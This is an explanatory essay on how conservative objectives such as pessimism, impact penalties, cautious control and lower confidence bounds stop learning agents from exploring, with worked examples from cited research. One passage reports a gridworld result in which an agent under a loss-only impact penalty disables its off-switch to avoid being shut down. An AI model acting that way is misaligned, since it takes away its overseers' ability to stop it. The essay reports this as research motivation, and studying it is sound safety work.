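# Conservative objectives and exploration in learning agents

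## How caution can keep an agent from learning

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes the results, and uses them to choose better actions later. Its designers give it an objective, which is a rule for ranking possible actions. To prevent accidents, some designers use a conservative objective, which ranks actions lower for being uncertain, novel or far-reaching. But an agent learns largely by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. If its objective penalizes those actions heavily enough, the agent stops taking them and doesn't correct the errors in its model of the world.

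*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but with no caution it may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet and short it. If it avoids everything unfamiliar, it never finds a better way to mop.

### The agent, its world-model and an unlabelled switch

Suppose a household robot tidies a flat. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation (what its camera shows) and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the flat is clean. The actions, observations and rewards so far make up its history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The value of a policy is the reward the robot can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

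To estimate that value, the robot needs a world-model, a usually probabilistic account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It may hold many world-models at once and give each a probability. The robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. A model gains weight relative to another if it gave the observation a higher probability, and their relative weights stay the same if both gave it the same probability.

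The robot finds an unlabelled wall switch in the hallway. In one of its world-models, the switch turns on a lamp that would let the robot clean the dark end of the hallway every day. In another, the switch cuts the power to the freezer. Nothing in the robot's history favours either model, and pressing the switch would immediately show which is right. Pressing it for that reason would be exploration, which means taking an action partly for what it will reveal and not only for its immediate reward.

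### How the loop closes

The robot has two models that differ only in what they predict will happen if it presses the switch, and one predicts that the food in the freezer will spoil. A cautious objective therefore ranks pressing the switch below leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. The rest of the day goes as both models predicted, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The next morning, the robot has the same models and objective, so it makes the same choice. It has made no mistake in reasoning. Its uncertainty about the switch justified its caution, but that caution kept it from collecting the data that would have resolved the uncertainty.

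*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a simple example of an agent with two actions, left and right. Left always gives a reward of 0.1 and right always gives 1. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks ties at random. If it happens to go left first, its estimate for left rises above 0 while its estimate for right stays at 0, so it goes left every time after that. So with probability one half, the agent never finds the better action. In that case, its regret, meaning the reward it loses relative to a reference policy (here the best one), grows by 0.9 every round. If both estimates had started at 2, going left would have lowered the estimate for left towards 0.1, and the agent would soon have tried right.

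A learner that overrates an action will take it, get a disappointing result and correct the estimate, but one that underrates an action avoids it and so doesn't correct the estimate. Psychologists and organisation theorists call this the Hot Stove Effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists even when the learner samples the worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it altogether. This result implies that mild caution weakens the loop between underestimation and avoidance but does not remove it. Most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating an option in this setting.

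The effect also occurs when caution has nothing to do with safety. Some widely used algorithms for training neural-network agents rank actions by a lower bound on their estimated value, because plain estimates tend to be too high. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls the consequence "pessimistic underexploration". The policy concentrates around the action that looks best under the lower bound, so the agent stops trying the distant actions that would reveal that the best action is elsewhere. If the agent explores using an upper bound instead, it tries actions whose value is overestimated, and the results correct the estimate.

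People fall into the same loop. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) gave participants blocks to place on a machine. Most kinds of block earned a reward, and one kind brought a penalty. The true rule combined two features (for example, only blocks with white stripes were bad). Adults tended to settle on a simpler rule, such as that all striped blocks were bad, and then avoided the blocks that would have refuted it. Children aged four to seven kept trying those blocks and learned the true rule better, although they expected a penalty from them just as the adults did. In a further experiment, Liquin and Gopnik gave adults the kind of evidence that children had collected, and gave children the kind that adults had collected. Each group then learned like the other. This suggests that the adults' error came more from missing data than from any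 difference in how the two groups reasoned. However, the children's curiosity made them less efficient than adults at turning what they had learned into reward.

Leike and Hutter (2015) formalised the loop in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* using AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that gives some probability to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They pick any computable policy and add an environment to the agent's beliefs. This environment behaves exactly as the agent's other beliefs predict as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call going to hell.

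Suppose the agent's prior, its starting probabilities, assigns a probability of 1/(1+ε) to the hell environment, where departing from a given policy earns no reward and ε is any small positive number. While the agent follows the policy, hell and the other environments it considers possible produce identical observations, so no observation can lower the probability of hell. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so the agent keeps to the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives hell a probability of about 91%, and departing has an expected value of at most 0.091. The agent will therefore keep to a policy with an expected value of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if another action would in fact yield 1.

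Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. They deliberately chose a bad one, so their theorem does not imply that a typical agent gets stuck. But it does show that an agent can reason correctly and never learn what it needs to know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the result as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to become optimal. AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. It maximises ordinary expected reward, so all of its caution comes from its prior. An agent that plans for the worst case can behave the same way with a much less skewed prior, because a pessimistic world-model counts in full once the agent considers it at all.

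### Caution about truth, about effects and about known odds

People use "caution" for at least three things, and they affect learning differently.

Pessimism is caution about what is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that ranks policies by their value in the worst of the world-models it finds most probable. The household robot would leave the switch alone because, in one credible model, flipping it turns off the freezer. If the robot then found a wiring diagram showing that the switch controls a lamp, it would no longer have that reason for caution. New information can change what a pessimistic agent does, but pessimism also "discourages exploration", as Cohen and Hutter put it, so the agent is less likely to look for that information.

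An impact penalty makes an agent cautious about its effects by reducing its reward whenever it changes its surroundings. Designers use such penalties because they cannot list everything an agent might break. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the world's present state and its starting state, but noted that such an agent would resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. A better version compares what happens with what would have happened under a baseline policy, usually doing nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, described this "inaction" baseline as the common element in most approaches of the time. Later penalties measure change in other ways. Attainable utility preservation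 (AUP), for instance, counts changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

The wiring diagram might not help a robot with an impact penalty. Even if the robot knows precisely what the switch does, pressing it still lowers the robot's reward, because the penalty is for changing things, not for being uncertain about them. The penalty affects learning differently, because experiments, like the robot's other actions, usually change something and so lower its reward.

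An agent can also be cautious out of ordinary risk aversion, when it already knows the odds. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example in which one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while the other earns 310 every time (leaving out a later reward that is the same for both). A risk-neutral agent, which looks only at the average, takes the gamble. An agent that looks at the worst outcome takes the 310 and gives up one unit of average reward. Because it already knows the odds, the gamble would teach it nothing about them, so its caution does not create a loop that keeps it from learning.

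This last case is easily confused with pessimism because both agents choose the policy with the highest minimum value, and García and Fernández class both under "worst-case criterion". The risk-averse agent takes that minimum over the outcomes of a lottery it understands, whereas the pessimistic agent takes it over competing hypotheses about the world, most of which are false and could be ruled out with more data.

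### Heaven or Hell

If exploration never lost more than a little time or reward, an agent could escape the loop by trying everything early and then settling on what worked best. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees do roughly this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that these guarantees assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that someone regularly resets the agent to a fresh start. Neither assumption holds for a surgical robot, or for a household robot that starts a fire. Such an agent can enter a trap, a state from which it can never regain good performance.

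*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to what it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which, and it cannot undo its choice.

Hutter had described the same situation in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, with a reward of 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell. There are two possible environments, and the first action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Whichever action an agent takes first, it earns nothing over its lifetime of T steps in one of the environments, while an agent that knew the environment would earn T. Choosing by coin toss makes the expected loss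 T/2 in both environments, which still grows without limit as T increases. More intelligence does not help, because the agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking an action it cannot reverse.

The robot in the hallway has a safe option, leaving the switch alone, which makes its worst outcome milder but doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose leaving the switch alone gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The robot then loses 0.5 at every step forever if it never presses a switch that leads to heaven, or if it presses one that leads to hell.

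A policy of always exploring fails because the agent finds traps by falling into them. Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration methods, which either act at random now and then or treat every untried action as promising, make no attempt to avoid danger. If each untried action has an independent 1% chance of being a trap, an agent that sets out to try a hundred of them has a 63% chance of ending in one. Never exploring also fails, but the failure is less noticeable because the agent loses some reward at every step, as with the agent that goes left forever. Inaction isn't always safe either, since a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it.

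One response is to judge the agent more leniently. Hutter suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, so that the step into hell counts as one error rather than T. He reasoned that nobody deserves much blame for a choice made with too little information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reject such standards for high-stakes uses. Once an agent is in hell, all its actions are equally good, so it scores as a success from then on. Hutter's standard is a fair way to assess an agent's reasoning, but the lost reward is what matters to someone deciding whether to let the robot near the switch.

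Real agents are seldom as ignorant as the one in the puzzle. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, a question that takes very little prior knowledge to answer. Similarly, the robot might follow the cable from the switch or ask whoever lives in the flat. All proposals for escaping the loop rely on some extra source of information or safety, but they differ in which source they rely on.

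One approach is for the agent to weigh the value of information, the gain in expected reward from learning something before it chooses, against what it might lose by experimenting. Another is to limit exploration to a safe set, the states or actions that the agent can currently show to be safe under its assumptions. Cohen and Hutter keep the agent pessimistic and leave exploration to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent on request. Plaut et al. propose that the agent act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor for help when it cannot tell what is safe.

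## Why planning for the worst case stops exploration

A pessimistic agent ranks policies by their worst credible case, which often prevents exploration even though it doesn't forbid it. A small calculation shows why, and also shows that agents following other cautious rules would explore in the same situation.

### Ten rounds and an untried option

Suppose an agent must choose between two options in each of ten rounds. It knows the first option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. It has never tried the second, which gives either 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round, and one try would show which. The agent can ignore the second option, or try it in the first round and then stay with whichever option is better. Trying it later would only leave fewer rounds to benefit.

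| Policy | Untried option pays 0.9 | Untried option pays 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the known option | 5 | 5 |
| Try the other once, then choose | 9 | 4.6 |

The 4.6 comes from one round at 0.1 followed by nine at 0.5. The pessimistic agent compares the lowest number in each row, 5 against 4.6, and doesn't try. In the next round it compares 4.5 with 4.1 and again doesn't try. The gap is 0.4 no matter how many rounds remain. With a million rounds to go, the agent would give up a possible gain of 400,000 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4.

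A pessimistic agent accounts for learning when it evaluates a policy of testing an untried option, since the policy specifies what to do after each result. But the agent scores the policy by its worst case, in which the option is bad and the agent learns only that it should have stayed where it was. The information is useful only if the option is good, and the agent leaves that case out of the score.

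This also means that pessimism doesn't rule out every experiment. Suppose the agent knows that one of two untried options gives a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but not which is which. In the worst case, it tries the wrong one first and earns 0.1, then earns 0.9 for nine rounds, a total of 8.2. That is more than the 5 it would earn by staying with its current option, so a pessimistic agent explores. It doesn't explore if it has a credible model in which searching loses some reward and finds nothing better than what it already has. For most real experiments, such a model is easy to think of.

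An agent that maximises expected reward weighs both columns by their probabilities. If the good case has probability q, trying is worth 9q + 4.6(1 − q), which exceeds 5 when q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With n rounds left, the threshold is 1/(n + 1), which is 50% in the last round and about 1% with a hundred rounds to go. The threshold is lower when more rounds remain because the agent has more time to use what it finds.

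A third rule minimises the greatest possible regret, measured here against the best policy for whichever case is true. An agent that never tries the second option may get 5 when it could have had 9, a regret of 4. Trying it can lose at most 0.4, so an agent following this rule tries it, without needing any probabilities. If the agent could randomise, it would try with probability 10/11, which lowers its greatest expected regret to 0.36. The regret rule is also a worst-case rule, but unlike the pessimistic rule, it counts a missed gain as a loss.

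A pessimistic agent that ignores very improbable models, as Cohen and Hutter's does, will try the option if it initially assigns the bad case a low enough probability. Otherwise it keeps avoiding it, like the robot that never presses the switch.

### When one try can be fatal

Now suppose the bad case is a trap. If the agent tries the second option and it is bad, the agent earns 0 in all ten rounds. Trying the second option once is now worth either 9 or 0.

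The pessimistic agent compares 5 with 0 and refuses, as before. An agent using the regret rule now refuses too, since trying risks a regret of 5 and not trying risks only 4. The expected-value agent tries only if 9q is greater than 5, so its threshold rises from about 9% to 5/9, or about 56%. More rounds no longer lower this threshold, because a trap loses 0.5 and a success gains 0.4 in every remaining round.

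However, the regret rule doesn't reliably guard against traps. If the known option yielded 0.4 instead of 0.5, never trying the unknown option would risk a regret of 5, while falling into the trap would risk a regret of 4. An agent following the rule would therefore try the unknown option, however likely the trap was. The pessimistic agent would still refuse. It considers only which option has the better worst case and ignores both the size of the difference and what it might gain, so it gives the right answer about a probable trap but a poor one about a loss of 0.4.

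### The cautious controller

An agent can stop learning even if it doesn't plan for the worst case. Control engineers encountered this problem decades ago in adaptive control, where a controller steers a system while still estimating how the system responds.

Suppose a controller adjusts a valve to change the temperature of a chemical reactor by d degrees. Opening the valve by u changes the temperature by u times some gain, plus random noise. The controller doesn't know the gain. It has an estimate b, and the variance p measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the controller opens the valve by u, its expected squared error is

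(d − bu)² + pu² + the variance of the noise.

The first term is the miss that the controller would expect if its estimate were exact. The second is the extra error from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action:

u = bd/(b² + p) = (d/b) × b²/(b² + p).

A controller that treated its estimate as exact would choose d/b. Uncertainty shrinks that action by the factor b²/(b² + p), which also appears in Ritschel's lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Technical University of Denmark, 2026). Engineers call this "cautious control" because the controller responds less strongly when its estimates are uncertain (Dey and Moore, *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*, 1997).

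Smaller actions also produce less information, because noise hides the effect when the controller barely moves the valve. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives the variance of the gain estimate after an action u as pQ/(u²p + Q), where p is the variance before the action and Q is the variance of the noise. The table below uses an estimated gain of 1, a desired change of 1 degree and a noise variance of 1. The "full action" is the action the controller would take if it treated the estimated gain as exact, and it is always 1 here.

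| Variance p before acting | Cautious action | Variance after the cautious action | Variance after the full action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.45 | 0.8 |

When the variance is 4, the controller has the most to learn but takes the smallest action. This action removes about 14% of the controller's uncertainty, while the full action would remove 80%. The cautious action is still correct for the current step because its expected squared error is 1.8, compared with 5 for the full action and 2 for leaving the valve alone.

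As the variance grows, the action approaches zero and the variance stops falling. In that limit, the system "will never learn or act" (Klenske and Hennig), even if it is far from its target. This is the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

Whether exploration stops depends largely on whether the gain changes over time. If the gain is constant, even a small action removes a little uncertainty, so the next action can be slightly larger and the controller slowly recovers. If the gain drifts, old measurements go out of date and the variance grows between actions. Suppose drift adds 1 to the variance at every step, while the estimate and the desired change both stay at 1. When the variance is 4, a cautious action removes 0.55 and drift adds 1, so the next action is even smaller. A cautious action always removes less than 1,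 so the variance grows without limit. Full actions would hold it at about 1.6.

Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and considers it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. He says turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small. A small gain makes b²/(b² + p) small even when uncertainty is moderate. In *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* (1978), Sternby wrote that the method "seems to work well in many cases", but he too called turn-off a serious drawback.

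The cautious controller minimises expected error, so it isn't pessimistic in the sense of the ten-round example. Its problem is that it plans only one step ahead. Klenske and Hennig note that cautious control is optimal when one step remains, because there is no later step in which to use new information. In every round, the controller acts as the expected-value agent does in its last round, with a threshold of 50%. Ritschel calls any learning that results "accidental".

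A longer planning horizon therefore helps a cautious controller, but it would not help the pessimistic agent, which faces the same gap of 0.4 at every horizon. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) reports that many practical designs start from a cautious controller and add deliberate probing.

### Lower confidence bounds

To plan for the worst case, an agent needs to know how bad the worst case could be. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that give random rewards with unknown averages. It can estimate how bad each arm could be by putting a confidence interval around the arm's observed average, a range that very probably contains the true average. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) uses an interval that extends √(log(K/δ)/2n) on either side of the observed average.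 Here K is the number of arms, n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and δ sets how often the interval may miss the true average.

The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule picks the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. It is pessimistic because the lower end is the arm's value in the worst model that fits the data. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the arm with the highest upper end, so it is optimistic.

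Suppose arm A has averaged 0.5 over 200 trials and arm B has averaged 0.7 over 10. With two arms and δ at 0.05, A's interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, and B's from about 0.27 to 1.13. LCB picks A because its lower end is higher, while UCB picks B because its upper end is higher. An agent using UCB then gets more data on B, and if B turns out to be poor, the upper end of B's interval falls and the agent goes back to A. An agent using LCB gets more data on A. If A's true average is 0.5, the lower end of its interval climbs towards 0.5 as the agent becomes more certain about A, while B's stays at 0.27 because the agent gets no new data on B.

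Sentenac and colleagues show that LCB's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while UCB's grows roughly with the square root. Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies LCB's by 100 and UCB's by about 10. Their proof uses a problem in which the best arm has the fewest earlier trials and every other arm gives a fixed reward. If LCB doesn't pick the best arm in the first round, it never will. More earlier trials of the best arm would reduce the loss per round, but LCB would still incur it every round.

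### Why pessimism suits a fixed dataset

LCB discourages experimentation, but this is no disadvantage when the agent cannot experiment anyway, as in offline reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of earlier actions and rewards, such as medical records or logs of human driving. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why optimism is right only for an agent that can test what it overrates. Offline, optimism leads the agent to choose actions that the data barely support, and those actions fail when someone uses the policy.

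Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 uses of one treatment, with a success rate of 60%, and one use of each of twenty others, each with a true success rate of 30%. The chance that at least one of the twenty succeeded on its only use is 99.9%. An agent that picks the highest observed average will then choose a treatment with a perfect record and halve the success rate. LCB picks the treatment with 1,000 uses, because a single success is weak evidence of the true rate.

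Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this kind of error spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the data contain too little information about the best policy to identify it. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, and the penalty is larger where the data are thinner. Online algorithms often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration, so the penalty "simply flips the sign" of that bonus.

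Jin and colleagues proved that the penalty removes the loss from spurious correlation. The remaining loss depends on how well the record covers the best policy, so gaps in its coverage of worse policies do no harm. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case for linear Markov decision processes, a standard class of problems with a simple mathematical structure. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied LCB on records ranging from expert behaviour to an even spread over all actions, and showed that it can compete with any policy that the record covers.

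The advantage of pessimism depends on what it is compared with. Sentenac and colleagues point out that if the agent will act only once, LCB and UCB have about the same worst-case regret relative to the best arm. LCB does better relative to the policy that produced the record, especially when that policy concentrated on a few arms. A hospital whose main goal is to do no worse than its current doctors should therefore prefer LCB, and the case is strongest if those doctors are already good.

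### When the agent starts collecting its own data

Many agents now learn first from recorded data and then by acting. Once an agent starts acting, it can test its estimates, so the original reason for pessimism weakens. But the estimates and policies it learned from the data remain pessimistic.

Sentenac and colleagues tested the switch with 20 arms and 2,000 earlier trials, spread evenly over the first ten arms, which succeed half the time. Of the untried arms, nine succeed a quarter of the time and one succeeds three quarters of the time. LCB keeps to the arms tried earlier, so it loses an average of 0.25 per round relative to the best arm, or 50 after 200 rounds and 500 after 2,000. UCB loses more than LCB over 200 rounds, because it spends them testing poor arms, but far less over 2,000. When the researchers made the best arm as poor as the other untried ones, LCB lost less than UCB over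 both 200 and 2,000 rounds.

A similar pattern appeared with records of clicks on advertisements, where each arm was a program that chose which advertisement to show. When one of the new programs was better than the program in use, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds, but UCB earned more over 300,000.

Their own algorithm switches between the two rules using an exploration budget, which tracks how far the algorithm's reward is safely above a floor set from the earlier data. It follows UCB while the budget is positive and otherwise follows LCB, which rebuilds the budget. With a suitably strict budget, it performed nearly as well as the better of the two rules on the advertising data.

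In larger problems, a neural network called a critic estimates the value of each action, and pessimistic training lowers its estimates for actions that the record doesn't contain. This can cause too much exploration. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that agents trained this way often lost their good policy soon after they began to act. Suppose the policy is worth 0.5 but the critic estimates 0.1. If the agent tries an action worth 0.3, that action looks better than the policy, so the agent switches to it and does worse. In the paper's test, the agent recovered only as its estimates rose to a realistic level, which used up much of its new experience.

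Cal-QL, a method by Nakamoto and colleagues, keeps the critic from lowering its value estimates below those of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the record. If the reference in the example is worth 0.4, the action worth 0.3 no longer looks attractive. Cal-QL beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks and became a standard baseline.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, discard the old critic, keep a policy that imitates the recorded data, and briefly train a new critic before the agent acts. On a simulated puzzle for a robot arm, this raised one algorithm's final success rate from under 0.4 to about 0.7. On a stacking task, the new critic's estimates rose quickly while the inherited critic's stayed low. The algorithms in these tests had no explicit penalty for uncertainty. Li, Zhang and colleagues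 attribute the low estimates to data full of failed attempts, so an agent can inherit pessimism even without such a penalty. On most of the other robot tasks, the new critic did about as well as the old one.

It is sometimes better to keep what the agent learned offline than to discard it. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should preserve whichever is better, its trained policy or the behaviour recorded in its offline data. Continuing the conservative training that produced the policy is one way to preserve it. Their predictions of which kind of method would do better were right in 45 of 63 settings, and the opposite kind did better in only 3. Their predictions were usually right when either the policy or the recorded behaviour was clearly better. When the two were about equal, they expected the choice of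 method to make little difference, but this was true in only 2 of 8 settings.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of inherited optimism and pessimism. The researchers trained sets of policies on four records of two simulated robots learning to move. From each set they took the most optimistic policy, which sought the highest reward predicted by a learned world-model, and the most pessimistic, which kept to situations where that model was least uncertain. Each policy then practiced for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a changed one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a different reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

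| Starting policy | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| Pessimistic | 86.2 | 33.8 |

For all four records, the pessimistic policy did better on the original task and the optimistic policy did better on the changed task, although in one case the optimistic policy won by only 54.5 to 53.0. Pessimism hurt once the record no longer described the world, which is when an agent most needs new data.

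In a wider comparison over twelve records, Cal-QL scored 65.7 on the original tasks and 44.3 on the changed ones. An agent trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps scored 71.9 and 59.4. It also trained inside a learned world-model, which Cal-QL does not do, so inherited pessimism may explain only part of the gap. The researchers' method keeps several policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, and learns which to use in each situation. It scored 88.6 and 77.3, using some extra trial runs to choose its candidates. In a smaller test, choosing them without those runs lowered the average on changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4.

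The simulator returns these robots to a starting position at the end of every episode, so a bad experiment ruins at most one episode for the optimistic policies. The changed tasks are therefore like the first version of the ten-round example, where a bad try loses 0.4. The optimistic policies' success on them is no evidence that optimism would help where the bad case is a trap.

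## What impact penalties do to exploration

An impact penalty discourages even harmless experiments, because most experiments change something. The strength of this effect depends on what the designer compares the agent's behaviour with, what counts as a change, and how much weight the penalty has.

### Reward minus a weighted change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most impact penalties:

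penalised reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state).

The baseline state is the state that some default behaviour would have produced. The deviation measure d is how much the actual state differs from the baseline. The weight λ is how much reward the agent loses for each unit of d.

An agent penalized for differences from its starting state resists even changes that it didn't cause, as Amodei and colleagues noted. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, described a test of this on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. Because nobody has eaten the sushi in the starting state, the agent has an incentive to push it off the belt. An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the person would have eaten the sushi. A stepwise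 inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step.

The choice between these two baselines affects experiments that an agent can undo. Suppose the household robot presses the hallway switch, sees what happens and presses it again. Under the inaction baseline, the hallway is back to how it would have been, so the penalty stops. Under the stepwise baseline, the second press is a new departure from leaving things alone, and the robot may be penalised for both presses. In Krakovna's example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. The stepwise baseline then treats the open door as the default and penalises closing it. But the inaction baseline can also reward undoing the task. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

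Krakovna's deviation measure, relative reachability, compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could reach if it had done nothing. A robot that pushes a box into a corner loses every state in which the box is somewhere else. If it pushes the box against a wall, it loses fewer. States that become slower to reach can count as partly lost, so a robot that could repair a broken vase still receives some penalty for breaking it.

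Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, numbered 1 to N, besides the main reward R. In state s, the agent's reward for action a is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. Each difference therefore measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal. The vertical bars make gains and losses count equally. Both sums run over all N goals, and dividing by the second sum keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result. If an action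 destroyed the agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal, the fraction would be 1 and the agent would lose λ.

The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designer wants. Turner and his co-authors chose them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small gridworld, a test environment made of squares. Their explanation is that an action such as breaking expensive equipment interferes with so many goals that even a random sample will include some of them.

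### Why doing nothing can come out best

When the baseline is inaction, doing nothing carries no penalty, so the agent prefers another action only if the gain in expected reward exceeds the penalty. For an action that raises expected reward by g and causes a deviation of d, the penalty weight λ must be below g/d. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this result for a penalty modelled on AUP. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action except the baseline action has some penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action when λ is above some threshold.

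As the weight on an impact penalty rises, an agent tends to stop experimenting before it stops doing familiar work. Suppose a familiar action raises reward by 0.5 and changes the surroundings by one unit. An untried action changes them just as much, but has only a 10% chance of raising reward by 0.5 and otherwise adds nothing. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the familiar action at any weight below 0.5, but takes the untried one only at weights below 0.05.

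Planning further ahead encourages exploration here, though it did not for the pessimistic agent. Suppose one try shows whether the untried action works, and the agent can then repeat it or go back to doing nothing. Trying it beats doing nothing at any penalty weight below about 0.26 with ten rounds left, and below about 0.46 with a hundred. The agent counts the possible gain as well as the possible loss, so having more rounds in which to repeat a success makes the experiment more attractive. But the limit never reaches 0.5, because a successful action still incurs the penalty each time the agent uses it.

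Lindner and his co-authors expect more trouble in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. A robot that crosses a room alters the air currents slightly, and eventually the weather differs from what it would have been. Every action therefore has a large impact if it is measured in enough detail. If the designer lowers λ until the robot can move, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Better predictions make this worse, since an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. Exploration could therefore improve an agent's world-model and, by doing so, make the agent less willing to act.

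They consider the problem less serious when only unusual actions have such effects, because the agent can still do its normal work. But the actions an agent hasn't tried are often unusual ones, so a penalty that doesn't interfere with normal work may still rule out most experiments.

AUP penalizes an experiment less if the agent can easily reverse it. If a robot can switch a lamp off as easily as on, pressing the switch hardly changes which goals it can achieve, so the penalty is small. By contrast, a penalty on any difference from the starting state would apply in full for as long as the lamp stayed on. AUP still discourages experiments that use something up, break a seal or start a process that the agent cannot stop.

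Designers have no reliable rule for choosing the penalty weight λ. Krakovna's default suggestion is to start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent starts to do something useful. This works if the agent is both useful and careful across a wide range of weights. Lindner and colleagues point out that the range can be narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may then go straight from an inactive agent to an unsafe one.

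### When knowledge counts as impact

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more capable as well as for becoming less capable. Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains with a gridworld in which a person will shut the agent down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The agent can achieve nothing after a shutdown, so disabling the switch makes it more capable than doing nothing would. Under a version of AUP that penalised only losses, the agent disabled the switch. Designers therefore cannot reduce the penalty on learning simply by ignoring gains.

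Learning is also a gain in ability, since a robot that knows what a switch does can use it to pursue more goals. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the blog post that introduced AUP, treats any broad improvement in the agent's abilities as impact and predicts a steep penalty for general self-improvement. It also argues that any action that changes how well an agent can pursue its own goal changes how well it could pursue at least one other. If the auxiliary set contained every computable goal, AUP would therefore penalize the agent for gaining any useful information.

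A small example shows how large the penalty for gaining information can be. It is derived here from the definition in *Conservative Agency* and is not a result reported in the paper. The definition assumes that the agent can see the state of its environment. When it cannot, a standard approach is to treat the agent's beliefs as the state, so that learning something moves the agent to a new state.

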